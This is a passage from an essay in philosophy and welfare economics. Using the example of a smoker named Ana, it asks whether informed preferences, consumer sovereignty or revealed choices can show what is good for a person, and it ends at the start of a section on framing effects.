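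But this version applies only to definitions, not to identities like that of water and H₂O. Sympathisers of *Principia Ethica* have a different answer to those identities. Sharon Street, who holds that values depend on the standpoint of those who value, has given one form of it. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), she argues that another community's word for "good" could have picked out a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose use is better. If people elsewhere use "water" for some other liquid, they are talking about something else, but if they call it good to give cigarettes to children, and do so, we seem to disagree with them. On the identity view, each community might be right about its own property.

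This doesn't prove the identity is false, because a defender could say that we disagree with the other community about what to do, not about which property "good" stands for. But then the defender has to explain why the property our word happens to pick out should guide anyone's choices.

### What Ana would want if she knew more

Few philosophers now identify what is good for people with whatever they happen to want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. People can also fail to want what would benefit them, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. A more promising view appeals to *informed preference*, which is what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

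Suppose Ana wants her brand of cigarettes because she thinks it is harmless. She also craves nicotine, enjoys ten minutes outside with a neighbour who smokes, and wishes she could quit. Once she learned the truth, she would stop wanting the brand for that reason. She would still want her neighbour's company, though she might realise she could have it without smoking. The craving is harder to deal with because it needn't rest on any mistake, and someone who knew everything about nicotine could crave it as much as ever. If everything a fully informed Ana wanted were good for her, satisfying the craving would be good for her. David Lewis, Peter Railton and Michael Smith each avoid this result in a different way.

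*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it fully and accurately. So if Ana vividly imagined a life with cigarettes and a life without them, and then did not want to want cigarettes, her craving would not make them a value. A contented smoker might imagine both lives and still want to keep her taste for cigarettes.

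Lewis's definition refers to what "we" would value. According to Pigden, "we" means roughly a community, whereas Russell seems to have defined each individual's good by that individual's own desires. On Lewis's definition, then, whether smoking is a value might depend as much on Ana's neighbours as on Ana, which makes his theory less suitable for working out what is good for her in particular.

Because Lewis offers a definition, Pigden's weaker version of the open-question argument applies to it. Martin Luther would have thought it ridiculous to look to sinful people's desires for guidance about the good, and he wasn't misusing the word "good". Lewis replied that such doubts fade when we try to fill in the details, because we can't describe something bad that ideal people would value. Pigden answers with a science-fiction story in which aliens see humanity spreading from planet to planet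 and destroying each one. Our extinction could conceivably be good, yet even ideal human beings would not want it. This is a fair objection to a definition of what is good overall. It is a weaker objection to a definition of what is good *for Ana*, because it is harder to imagine something being good for her that she would not care about however well she understood it.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton asks what is good for a particular person. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends, and calls the resulting person A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. Railton doesn't use what A+ wants for himself, because that might not suit A. For example, A+ wants no more information because he already has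 all of it.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who does know this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even knowing how little he would enjoy them.

Ana-Plus would know the state of Ana's lungs, the strength of her cravings and exactly how withdrawal would feel. If Ana could quit after a few unpleasant weeks and then live for decades in better health, Ana-Plus would very probably want her to want to quit. If Ana were ninety and had few other pleasures, Ana-Plus might want her to keep enjoying her cigarettes. In both cases, Ana-Plus takes Ana's craving into account as a fact about her situation, but the craving does not itself count in favour of smoking.

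Railton hopes to justify this account by what it explains, as we justify chemistry, rather than by the meaning of "good". Another traveller, Tad, has the same complaint as Lonnie but wants clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better than Lonnie's did. Facts about Tad's body and circumstances make something good for him, and Tad-Plus would merely recognise those facts. Railton adds that even a complete moral sceptic could accept all this, because it is not yet an account of morality. We can use it to work out what is good for Ana, but we would need another premise to conclude that she ought to value it.

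In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith sets out three claims that each seem true: moral judgments express beliefs, people who make them necessarily have some motive to act on them, and motives consist of desires. But beliefs and desires are different, so it is hard to see how a moral belief could guarantee a desire. Smith's solution, developed in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is that the belief is about desires. Smith (2009) says that to judge something desirable is to believe that you would want it if you were "fully rational", meaning that your state of mind was beyond all rational criticism. If Ana believes that her fully rational self would want to quit, but she has no desire to quit, she is irrational by her own standards. Moral judgments therefore guarantee a motive only in people who are rational.

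Overton (1996), reviewing a related paper by Smith, distinguishes between following the example of one's rational self and taking its advice. A fully rational Ana might keep a packet of cigarettes in a drawer for guests and never touch it. If the actual Ana kept one there, she would smoke it by midnight. So she would do better to take her rational self's advice, which would probably be to keep no cigarettes at home.

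Smith also claims that fully rational people would all want the same things for the same circumstances, and that without this agreement no claim about what people have reason to do could be true. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith does not adequately justify either claim. If some fully rational people wanted a person in Ana's position to quit and others wanted her to carry on, then on Smith's theory there might be no truth about whether she had reason to quit. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, concluded that the book was wrong about what makes desires open to rational criticism when we want things for their own sake, and now looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

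### What behaviour still contributes

On all these theories, Ana could buy cigarettes every week without their being good for her. But her behaviour can still be evidence of what is good for her because, as Railton explains, trial and error can bring people's wants closer to what is good for them. In his example, Lonnie is ill abroad, gives in to a craving for milk and feels worse. Later he happens to drink some 7-Up, likes it, buys more, and feels much better the next morning. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, even if he never learns about dehydration.

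Railton thinks this process is common enough for us to predict that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and that their judgment will improve with experience. But he warns that someone can live an ordinary life without recognising some of their most basic interests.

The explanation also suggests when choices are good evidence. Trial and error works best when the results come quickly and the person can tell what caused them. If a certain fruit upsets Ana's stomach, she will know by the evening and probably stop buying it. Smoking relieves her craving within minutes but damages her lungs over decades, so she mostly learns to want another cigarette. Despite her added experience, her fiftieth purchase is hardly better evidence than her first that smoking is good for her.

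Sobel traces theories of informed preference to another idea of Mill's, the test of competent judges. According to this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option is better for her. Ana's year of purchases is therefore weak evidence of what is good for her, because she has smoked since she was fifteen and hardly knows the alternative. If she had gone two years without smoking, no longer felt any craving, and then chose to start again, that single choice would be stronger evidence than the year of purchases. It would still not be conclusive, because she would not yet have experienced lung disease.

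### Can one person know what every life is like?

A fully informed adviser is easy to imagine for a choice between two drinks, but much harder to imagine for a choice between whole lives. Sobel reports that David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and he himself have doubted that anyone could accurately grasp what all of a person's possible lives would be like. His example is a first kiss. To compare all your possible first kisses from experience, you would have to have each of them as someone who had never been kissed, which is impossible after the first one.

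Ana-Plus faces the same problem. She must know what it is like to be a sixty-year-old woman who has never wanted a cigarette, and what it is like to be one who has smoked for forty-five years. Experiencing either life might change how she sees the other. Cigarettes might seem comforting if she learned about the smoker's life first, but disgusting if she learned about the non-smoker's life first. If her verdict depends on the order, there may be no single answer to what she would want for Ana.

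Railton anticipated some of this worry. We often know how someone's desires would change after a small change in belief. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want to act on his desire for milk if he learned what milk would do to him. A large change in belief can be made up of many small ones, so perhaps we can work out what A+ would desire one small change at a time. But Railton says this depends on the order of the changes making no difference in the end, which he calls a "big 'if'". In the case of the first kiss, the order does seem to matter.

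Under a more modest theory, Ana would need only the information that bears on her present choice. That may be enough for most practical purposes. She can learn a lot about withdrawal and lung disease without living out every possible life, and if she would want to quit regardless of which she learned about first, the problem doesn't arise. But this theory gives up the claim that there is always a single fully informed preference, and someone has to decide which information is relevant.

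### Why correct desires at all?

These theories all begin with the idea that people's attitudes help determine what is valuable. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who believes this should look to attitudes that people don't have. He compares desires with a watch. It makes sense to check the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, the reading could never be wrong, and nobody would need to change the battery. Similarly, if Ana's desires make things good for her, it seems they can't be mistaken. If we correct her desires to match what is good for her, we are assuming that what is good for her doesn't depend on them.

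One answer is that we should use informed desires because they give more believable results. Enoch replies that a theory needs more support than a good fit with our verdicts. According to Sobel's summary, Enoch concludes that theories based on actual desires have a clear rationale but give absurd results, and that switching to informed desires improves the results but leaves the theory without a rationale.

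Sobel answers that informed desires are desires for things *as they really are*, unlike Ana's desire for a harmless brand. Sobel compares this with testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between samples and change the order to make sure that she tastes each flavour properly. They can do this without assuming that one flavour is her favourite regardless of what she likes.

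Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's answer does seem to justify correcting desires that rest on a false picture of their object. It doesn't justify ignoring Ana's craving, because she knows exactly what Friday's cigarette will be like and craves exactly that. If she did not want to have the craving, Lewis would ignore it, but this raises Watson's question of why a desire about a desire should count for more. Sobel reports that Smith made a similar objection.

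Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat people who admit that informed preference differs from our ordinary notion of value and propose it as a replacement. Sobel thinks that most defenders of informed preference, including Lewis and Railton, have offered it in roughly this spirit. But they then need to say why we should adopt the replacement, which is a normative question.

### Who decides what counts as reasoning well?

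Smith's definition refers to a state of mind beyond all rational criticism, which is already a normative notion. Even if the definition is correct, the complete file on Ana, which contains no normative words, is not enough to determine which states of mind are beyond criticism. We would have to add a standard of good reasoning before we could work out what she would want if she were fully rational. The definition may still capture something important about how two normative notions are related, but we can't use it to derive what is desirable from facts alone.

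Railton's description of A+ is mostly factual. In principle, a psychologist could say whether someone has complete knowledge, imagines things vividly and chooses effective means to her ends. But *On the limits of idealized values* lists several other ways to idealise a person, including a long process of reflection and argument, removing "biases", removing attitudes the person doesn't endorse, and adding willpower or empathy. These could lead to different verdicts about Ana. With full information alone, she might decide that her Friday cigarettes were worth the risk. With more empathy as well, she might want to quit for her daughter's sake. To choose between these two versions of Ana, we need to know which one's wants should have authority over the actual Ana.

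If "reasoning well" is a normative phrase, the informed-preference definition has a norm built into it. If a defender of the definition replaces the phrase with a factual description, we can sensibly ask whether what the person described would want is really good for Ana, and Moore's question is open again. Railton can accept this, because an open question doesn't refute an identity. But he then needs some other reason to believe the identity, and it is not clear that explanations like the one about Tad are enough. They may show that people who drink clear liquids when dehydrated feel better. A critic can accept that and still ask why feeling better, or wanting what Tad-Plus would want him to want, is what makes a thing good for Tad.

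The writer of the tobacco memo could use Railton's identity as the missing bridge premise. The argument would then be valid if the writer could also show that Ana-Plus would want Ana to want the cigarettes. But the receipts only record what Ana bought while she had cravings and perhaps false beliefs about her brand. To infer from them what Ana-Plus would want, the writer would have to know which purchases came from a craving, which from a mistake, and which from something Ana would still want for herself if she knew better.

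## Taking people's choices as the measure of their welfare

Instead of defining "good for Ana", the writer of the tobacco memo could state as a premise what economists call *consumer sovereignty*, that people are better off with what they choose than with anything else they could have chosen. If Ana's purchases all fit one ordering of baskets, then under this premise the ordering also ranks how well off she would be with each basket. A tax that leaves her with a lower-ranked basket therefore makes her worse off. Hume could not fault the form of this argument, but he would want a reason to believe the premise.

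### Must economists stay out of ethics?

Many economists have avoided stating the premise because they thought it did not belong in a science. Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He wrote that economics deals with "ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations", and that a "logical gulf" separates them. Robbins used this distinction to attack a popular argument for taxing the rich, that an extra pound does more for a poor man than for a rich one. He thought no evidence could establish the comparison, and that anyone who made it was doing ethics.

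Robbins's gulf is Hume's law. In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) argues that this law doesn't support Robbins's conclusion. An economist can't validly derive "we should try to maintain full employment" from facts alone, but starting with both facts and values, and including that sentence among the axioms, is consistent with Hume's law. Value statements also have factual consequences. If we call Ana poor, we are partly evaluating her situation, but we can also use the description to predict some of what she will buy.

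To keep values out of economics, Robbins needed a further premise, that economists ought to avoid them. One possible support Mongin considers is Francis Bacon's view that people who pursue knowledge for its own sake also end up with the most useful knowledge. If Bacon was right, economists should keep their factual work separate, but they could still do normative work in another branch of the subject. To rule that out, Robbins would need something like emotivism, the theory that value statements only express feelings, along with the claim that nobody can discuss values rationally. He came close to this when he wrote that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine". Mongin replies that most philosophers now reject emotivism, and that even its remaining supporters would probably accept that people can discuss values rationally.

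Robbins also borrowed an argument from the sociologist Max Weber, that economists can stay neutral by taking people's ends as given and studying only the means. Robbins's example is Robinson Crusoe, who doesn't have enough wood both to fence his ground and to make good fires. Mongin answers that these two ends don't settle how Crusoe should divide the wood, so the economist has to attribute to him a preference ordering over combinations of fence, fire and wood. Applied economists who build such an ordering for a client assume that it is consistent, and each such assumption is arguably a value judgement. Mongin's case seems right, and it means the memo's writer can assert consumer sovereignty without ceasing to be an economist.

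### Is "better off" a value judgement?

Little (1950), in *A Critique of Welfare Economics*, showed that economists could base the theory of welfare directly on market choices, without the older utilitarian ideas. We can observe that Ana chose cigarettes when she could have had fruit. But Little thought economists who then call her "better off" with the cigarettes are making a value judgement, because people ordinarily use those words to recommend what they describe. A minister who reads that a cigarette tax will leave smokers worse off will take this as a reason against the tax. If "worse off" meant only "with a basket of goods they would not have chosen", the minister would have a reason to oppose the tax only if people should, other things being equal, have what they would choose.

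Some of the economists who rebuilt welfare economics after Robbins agreed. Their central principle, from Pareto, was that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Mongin notes that Abram Bergson called this a "value proposition" in 1938.

Others thought that economists could avoid the judgement. *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics* (Hands, 2013) traces the long dispute that followed. Chris Archibald argued in 1959 that economists can take people's choices as an index, call it "welfare", and study how different arrangements affect it, without believing that a higher index is good. Pieter Hennipman agreed, noting that one may well prefer an inefficient Gestapo to an efficient one. Blaug held that calling something an improvement in welfare means calling it desirable. Hands concludes that Blaug and Hennipman often talked past each other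 because they never agreed on what "normative" meant. The meaning of "good for people" also matters. If it meant helping their genes to survive, whether people choose what is good for them would be an ordinary factual question.

Archibald's way of talking is coherent, but a memo that adopts it gives the minister no reason to drop the tax. It can support only the conditional claim that if the minister wants smokers to have what they would choose, the minister should not raise the tax. Hennipman accepted this limit.

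### Rothbard's attempt to do without the premise

The American economist Murray Rothbard didn't think conditional advice was neutral either. An economist who considers the Federal Reserve harmful might do best to give it advice that makes it fail, so an economist who helps it succeed is endorsing its aims. Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, tried something bolder, which was to draw conclusions about welfare from choices "without engaging in ethical judgments". The argument runs as follows:

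1. When two people trade voluntarily, each chooses what they get over what they give up.
2. So each prefers what they get.
3. So each benefits.
4. Nobody else has demonstrated a loss by acting.
5. So the trade increases "social utility", which goes up when somebody gains and nobody loses.

Rothbard concludes that the free market always increases social utility. He also concludes that no act of government ever can, because governments rely on taxes, which people pay under threat.

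The value premise enters at step 3, where Rothbard writes that both parties "benefit (or more strictly, expect to benefit)". But if Ana buys her brand because she believes it is harmless, she expects a benefit that she won't get. If she buys cigarettes for her father, she may not expect to benefit at all.

Rothbard could reply that "benefits" just means "gets what she preferred when she chose". Step 3 then follows from step 2 without any ethical premise. But the conclusion that the market always benefits the people who use it would mean only that they trade when they prefer to. Rothbard also insists that preferences can change from moment to moment, so Friday's purchase demonstrates only Friday's preference. Ana might regret it by Saturday and would still have benefited in this sense. He admits that economists who *recommend* whatever increases social utility are making an ethical judgement.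 But the recommendation is attractive only if social utility has something to do with people's lives going well, and step 3 assumes that link.

Step 4 is also weak. Rothbard sets aside the envious man who hates other people's gains, because a man who only complains might be joking or lying. By the same reasoning, we could ignore a neighbour who hates the smoke from Ana's balcony but does nothing about it. If we can't tell whether he loses, we don't know whether social utility has gone up. Rothbard is less strict when a government forbids a trade. He counts both would-be traders as losers because they would otherwise have traded, although they never demonstrated that preference by acting on it.

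### What the premise might mean

Economists who rely on people's choices may be making a claim about what welfare *consists in*. On this constitutive reading, cigarettes are better for Ana than fruit because she prefers them. The memo then has a complete ranking of her baskets, and no doctor could show that the ranking is wrong about what is good for her. This reading assumes that people's lives go better when their preferences are satisfied, and that their choices reveal those preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) notes that philosophers and welfare economists often rely on both assumptions.

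Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson treat choices only as *evidence* of welfare. This doesn't require a theory of what welfare is, but it does require conditions under which people choose well. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, reports three such conditions from Hausman: people know enough about their options, judge them sensibly, and choose for their own benefit. To tell whether people meet these conditions, economists can rely on platitudes, such as that good friends usually make life better and that people need adequate food. The memo could then conclude that the tax probably makes Ana worse off, but a lung scan would be evidence against this.

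Some people think that governments should *respect* choices whatever this does for welfare. This view needs a moral premise about freedom, or about who has the authority to run Ana's life. It would support an objection to banning cigarettes, but not the claim that Ana is worse off without them, and it provides no amounts to weigh against the cost of treating lung disease. It also departs from most welfare economics, which has been *welfarist*. Mongin (2006) explains in *A Concept of Progress for Normative Economics* that welfarists take individual utilities to be all the information that a judgement about society requires.

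These readings are easy to confuse. Blaug and Hennipman both equated consumer sovereignty with the claim that each person is the best judge of their own interests. Hands objects that the term seems to mean that consumers are free to choose, not that they always choose what is best for them. Someone could believe in that freedom and still expect people to use it badly.

Robert Sugden defends a view close to the respect reading, on which economists should aim to give people as much opportunity as possible to make whatever voluntary transactions they might want to make. Fanciullo objects that Sugden's view might rate a policy under which everybody slept through their lives as highly as one under which they flourished, if both left them the same opportunities. This is a good objection if opportunity is supposed to measure how well lives go, but it has less force against someone who thinks that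 governments owe people opportunities and that what people do with them is their own business.

### Mistakes and sacrifices

False beliefs cause trouble for the constitutive reading. Its defenders can say that Ana wanted a harmless cigarette and didn't get one, so her preference was never satisfied. That is a fair reply, but it requires knowing what she believed, and her receipts show only the brand. On the evidential reading, her purchase is poor evidence because she doesn't know enough about what she is buying. Someone who wants to respect her choice can still tell her the truth with a warning label, since that leaves the decision to her.

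Concern for others is a harder problem. Suppose Ana takes a month of night shifts so that a colleague with a sick child won't have to. She knows how hard it will be, and she spends the month exhausted. She got what she preferred, so the constitutive reading implies that she is better off. Fanciullo thinks cases like this refute that reading. He adds that correcting for irrationality doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person might also accept a harm to spare someone else.

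One reply is that Ana would have felt even worse if she had refused. That is sometimes true, but Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment shows why it needn't be. Another reply is to count only her preferences about her own life, but then someone must decide what counts as part of her life, and it isn't obvious whether her daughter's health does.

People's choices also reveal less when they can act on principle as well as for their own benefit. Silva-Leander (2011) models a version of this problem in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*. If Ana chooses one option over another, we can infer that her own utility favoured it, her principles did, or both did, but we can't tell which. When nothing more is known, Silva-Leander assumes that the two motives are equally likely, but Ana's choice doesn't reveal this.

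The evidential reading can easily accommodate the night shifts, since Ana wasn't choosing for her own benefit and so her choice isn't evidence of her welfare. But for the same reason, it has to exclude much of what people buy for their families. The respect reading has the least trouble here, because its defenders can honour Ana's sacrifice without claiming it was good for her.

### Two senses of "preference"

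Fanciullo thinks that the standard view seems plausible only because "preference" has two senses. In an example Fanciullo borrows from Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. We can say that Jill preferred wine but drank water, or that she preferred water because of her promise. Her *genuine* preference, for wine, depends only on what attracts or repels her, while her *behavioural* preference, for water, depends on everything that moves her to act.

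By definition, people always choose what they behaviourally prefer, but getting it may not benefit them. Genuine preferences are more closely connected to welfare. Fanciullo argues that whenever such a preference seems to us to be satisfied, we are at least somewhat better off. But people often act against their genuine preferences, for instance by going to the dentist. So "we choose what we prefer" is true of behavioural preferences, and "we are better off when we get what we prefer" is plausible of genuine ones. If the memo relies on both sentences, it uses "prefer" in two different senses.

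This diagnosis is convincing, though one of Fanciullo's examples is not. Someone who chooses ten minutes of torture over twenty gets what she behaviourally prefers, and Fanciullo points out that the ten minutes do her no good. But consumer sovereignty implies only that she is better off than she would have been with twenty minutes, and she is. Fanciullo also goes too far in treating choice as too weakly connected to genuine preference to be evidence of it. When Ana picks a pear over an apple for her own lunch, no promise or duty is involved, and her choice is quite good evidence of which one attracts her. Fanciullo's own explanation of Hausman's conditions is that people who meet them will choose what they genuinely prefer.

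Cravings are still a difficult case. Fanciullo accepts that someone who enjoys an addictive drug is better off at that moment, even if the drug harms her later. But if Ana no longer enjoys smoking and still feels drawn to it, it is hard to say whether she genuinely prefers to smoke. Fanciullo also knows of no reliable way to measure genuine preferences, and suggests that economists look instead at people's opportunities to satisfy them, through things like health, work and friends.

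### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Some preferences pass all of Hausman's tests and still seem a poor guide to welfare. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose Ana once wanted to train as a nurse, but the local college wouldn't admit mothers of small children. Over the years she came to see nursing as dirty, thankless work. The college then changes its rule and offers her a place, and she turns it down. Her preference passes Hausman's tests because she knows what the job involves, isn't confused, and is thinking of her own interests.

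Sen points out that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little and to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant longing would be unbearable. If we measure their welfare by how far they get what they want, they may appear to be doing well, and they will appear better off the more they have given up.

But adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A man too short for professional basketball does well to find another ambition, and nobody thinks he is mistaken about what is good for him. Elster therefore distinguished people who deliberately shape their desires to fit what is possible from people whose desires change without their noticing. He also suggested that a preference that merely adapted to a lack of options will tend to change back when the options return, whereas one based on experience will not. This test is useful but imperfect. Ana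 might still dislike nursing after the college changes its rule simply because she has disliked it for so long.

Defenders of informed preference can ask what Ana would want if she vividly understood both lives. This may be the best reply on the constitutive reading, but lowered hopes need not come from ignorance, so they could survive full information. On the evidential reading, economists can check her choice against other evidence, such as how people like her fare when they do train. Those who want to respect her choice can say that overruling her now would be insulting, and that the wrong was the college's old rule. This last reply seems right about how to treat Ana, but it doesn't make her refusal a measure of how well off she is. Calling the rule a deprivation but the basketball player's height bad luck also requires a view of what people should have been able to choose.

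### What follows about efficiency if we grant the premise

Suppose we put these doubts aside and agree that people are better off whenever they get what they prefer. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, ask how much an economist could then learn from a finite list of each person's purchases about whether a given division of goods is *Pareto efficient*. A division is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

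Their central idea is that one basket can *best* another. Ana's purchases reveal some baskets to be at least as good for her as a basket y, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, and adding more goods to such a basket keeps it at least as good. Basket x bests y if x is an average of baskets that are all at least as good as y in this sense. It strictly bests y if at least one of them is revealed to be strictly better. Chambers and Echenique prove two main results:

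- Every increasing, concave utility function that fits Ana's purchases ranks x above y if, and only if, x strictly bests y.
- A division of goods is efficient for *some* such utility functions if, and only if, no other division of the same goods gives each person a basket that bests their present one, and gives at least one person a basket that strictly bests it.

Ana's two original trips leave many comparisons open. The functions U and V both fit those trips, but only one of them ranks six packets above three packets and four bags, so neither basket is strictly better for her than the other.

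Their example with two people shows what this means for efficiency. Let one of them be Ana, with four new receipts:

| Prices (packet, bag) | Ana buys (packets, bags) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 2) | (4, 0) | 4 |

The other is Carl, who has just moved in next door and has no receipts. Suppose Ana has four bags of fruit and Carl has one packet of cigarettes. Could that allocation be efficient?

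Ana would prefer to swap a bag for Carl's packet, which would take her from (0, 4) to (1, 3). At prices (2, 1) she bought (1, 2) when (0, 4) cost the same, so (1, 2) is at least as good for her as (0, 4). The basket (1.5, 2.5) contains more of both goods than (1, 2), so it is strictly better than (0, 4). Since (1, 3) is an average of (1.5, 2.5) and (0, 4), with weights of two thirds and one third, it is also strictly better than (0, 4). The present division is therefore efficient only if the swap would make Carl worse off, which means that he must prefer a packet to a bag. Nothing rules that out, so the division might be efficient.

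Suppose instead that Ana has four packets and Carl has one bag. By the same reasoning, Ana would gladly swap a packet for his bag, so this division is efficient only if Carl prefers a bag to a packet. Either division might be efficient, but they can't both be, and if Carl likes packets and bags equally, neither is.

If a receipt showed that Carl once bought a bag when a packet cost the same, we could conclude that a bag is at least as good for him as a packet. Swapping his packet for one of Ana's four bags would then leave him no worse off and Ana better off, so the first division would certainly be inefficient. The second would still be only possibly efficient. A division that fails the test is inefficient for all tastes that fit the data and the assumptions, while one that passes is efficient for at least some of those tastes, which may not be the ones the people have.

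The averaging step also assumes that if Ana likes two baskets equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. Her purchases at fixed prices could never refute this, but it might be false. For example, she might like a weekend of heavy smoking and a weekend of clean living equally, but like a mixture of the two less.

Even if we could show that a division was efficient, we would know little about what to do. A division that gives Ana everything and Carl nothing is efficient if she would miss anything we took from her. As Hands explains, there are usually infinitely many efficient divisions, and Bergson and Samuelson held that economists needed ethical judgements from outside economics to choose among them.

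### Where behaviour leaves welfare open

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that no version of the revealed-preference approach can rank people's welfare while staying neutral about what they ought to care about. Kolmar identifies five points at which behaviour leaves welfare open. Each of them arises for Ana, even if her choices are perfectly consistent:

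- *How we divide up the options.* Ana pays a little extra for cigarettes in a plain packet over the same cigarettes in a packet with a picture of a diseased lung. If these are different goods, abolishing the plain packet makes her worse off. If they are the same good, she loses nothing that matters. To decide, we need a view about whether packaging should matter to her.
- *What her preferences range over.* She would give up smoking if it made her daughter happy. We have to decide whether preferences about her daughter's life bear on Ana's own welfare.
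- *How she chooses.* Perhaps she takes the first thing on the shelf that is good enough. Her purchases then show that cigarettes are acceptable to her, but fruit might suit her better.
- *The social technology*, which we can take to be the way in which people's separate choices combine to produce what each of them gets. Everyone at Ana's work smokes during breaks, and she smokes so as not to stand alone. She might prefer that nobody smoked, but the shop doesn't sell that.
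- *How satisfying a preference feels.* Two women with identical receipts may differ completely, because one enjoys every cigarette and the other feels only relief. We have to decide how much the difference in experience matters.

Making a choice can itself leave people feeling guilty, proud or anxious, which complicates using their choices to measure their welfare. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) study this problem. Ana might enjoy a cigarette that a friend hands her but feel guilty about the same cigarette if she bought it herself.

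Kolmar adds a sixth problem, that people sometimes choose among options they have never experienced. If Ana has never swum and turns down the council's offer of a year's free swimming, her refusal is based on a guess about what swimming would be like.

Some of these questions are partly factual. A psychologist could find out whether Ana stops at the first acceptable item, but couldn't tell from this alone whether an acceptable item is good enough for her, or whether she is worse off for missing the fruit. Kolmar's case against neutrality therefore seems strong.

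Kolmar also draws a more ambitious conclusion, the "collapse thesis". Revealed-preference theorists consider themselves subjectivists, who hold that what is good for Ana depends on her own attitudes. But according to Kolmar, every usable version of their theory relies on claims about what is basically good for her regardless of her attitudes.

A defender could try to answer this with premises that defer to Ana, such as the premise that packaging counts only if Ana, having thought about it, believes that it should. This is a value premise, and the memo would have to state it, but it doesn't make plain packets good or bad for her independently of her attitudes. Kolmar could ask why her considered attitudes should have more authority than the ones she has at the counter, and the defender would have to give a normative answer. Still, a subjectivist can accept a claim about *which of Ana's attitudes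 count* without accepting a claim about *which things are good for her*.

This defence works less well where Ana has no settled attitude, such as on how much pleasure should weigh against health. The defender can then leave some options unranked. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) shows that when people's preferences are incomplete, information about their well-being gives a range rather than a single figure. Anyone who wants a complete ranking for policy has to make a normative choice about how to fill the gaps.

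How much this matters depends on the case. If the minister proposed a tax on pears, which Ana eats for her own lunch and enjoys, almost any reasonable premises would imply that the higher price makes her worse off, at least before we count what the government does with the money. With cigarettes, the answer depends on whether we give more weight to her purchases or to her wish to quit. The memo's writer could state both premises and report what follows from each, but could then no longer claim that Ana's purchases alone show that the tax will harm her.

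## Deciding which choices count when they conflict

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the group that read about lives saved, 72% chose the sure programme, compared with only 22% in the group that read about deaths.

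If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently after reading the other description. The wording is a *frame*, a feature of the situation that affects people's choices although we judge that it doesn't affect how good the options are. An official who wanted to follow these people's preferences would have to decide which answers to follow, and couldn't decide that from the percentages. Asking people to be consistent wouldn't be enough either, because always taking the sure programme and always gambling are both consistent.

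The same problem arises for Ana at work. Some days the canteen puts cake at the front of the counter, and other days it puts pears. She takes whichever is at the front. Is she better off with cake or with a pear?

### Three values that usually agree

Economists who try to answer this question rely on three values that are easy to confuse when people's choices are stable. C₁ is the ranking Ana's choices follow on days when cake is at the front, and C₂ is the ranking they follow on days when pears are. B₁ and B₂ rank what is *better* for her on those same days, respectively.

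- **Normative individualism.** What is better for Ana depends on her own choices. Cake can be better for her than a pear only if she would choose it over a pear in at least one frame, and it must be better if she would choose it in every frame.
- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for Ana is the same in every frame, so B₁ = B₂.
- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each frame, whatever Ana chooses is better for her, so B₁ = C₁ and B₂ = C₂.

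Suppose her choices do not vary with the frame, so that C₁ = C₂. She then chooses the same option from any pair in every frame, and normative individualism implies that this option is better for her in every frame. B₁ and B₂ therefore both match the one ranking she chooses by, as the other two values require. An economist who assumes that choices are stable can consistently hold all three values.

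In the canteen, C₁ and C₂ differ. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for Ana on cake days and a pear is better on pear days, but under normative context-independence, what is better for her can't change with the day. Normative individualism doesn't settle which is better, because she chooses each in some frame. The economist has to give up consumer sovereignty or normative context-independence, or leave cake and pears unranked.

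We could keep both values by denying that position is a frame. Perhaps Ana dislikes reaching across the counter, so cake at the front and cake at the back are different options for her. This is plausible in the canteen case but not in the disease case, since 200 survivors are no better off for being counted as saved. In either case, anyone who calls something a frame has already judged that it doesn't matter, as in Kolmar's example of the plain packet.

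### Following only the unanimous choices

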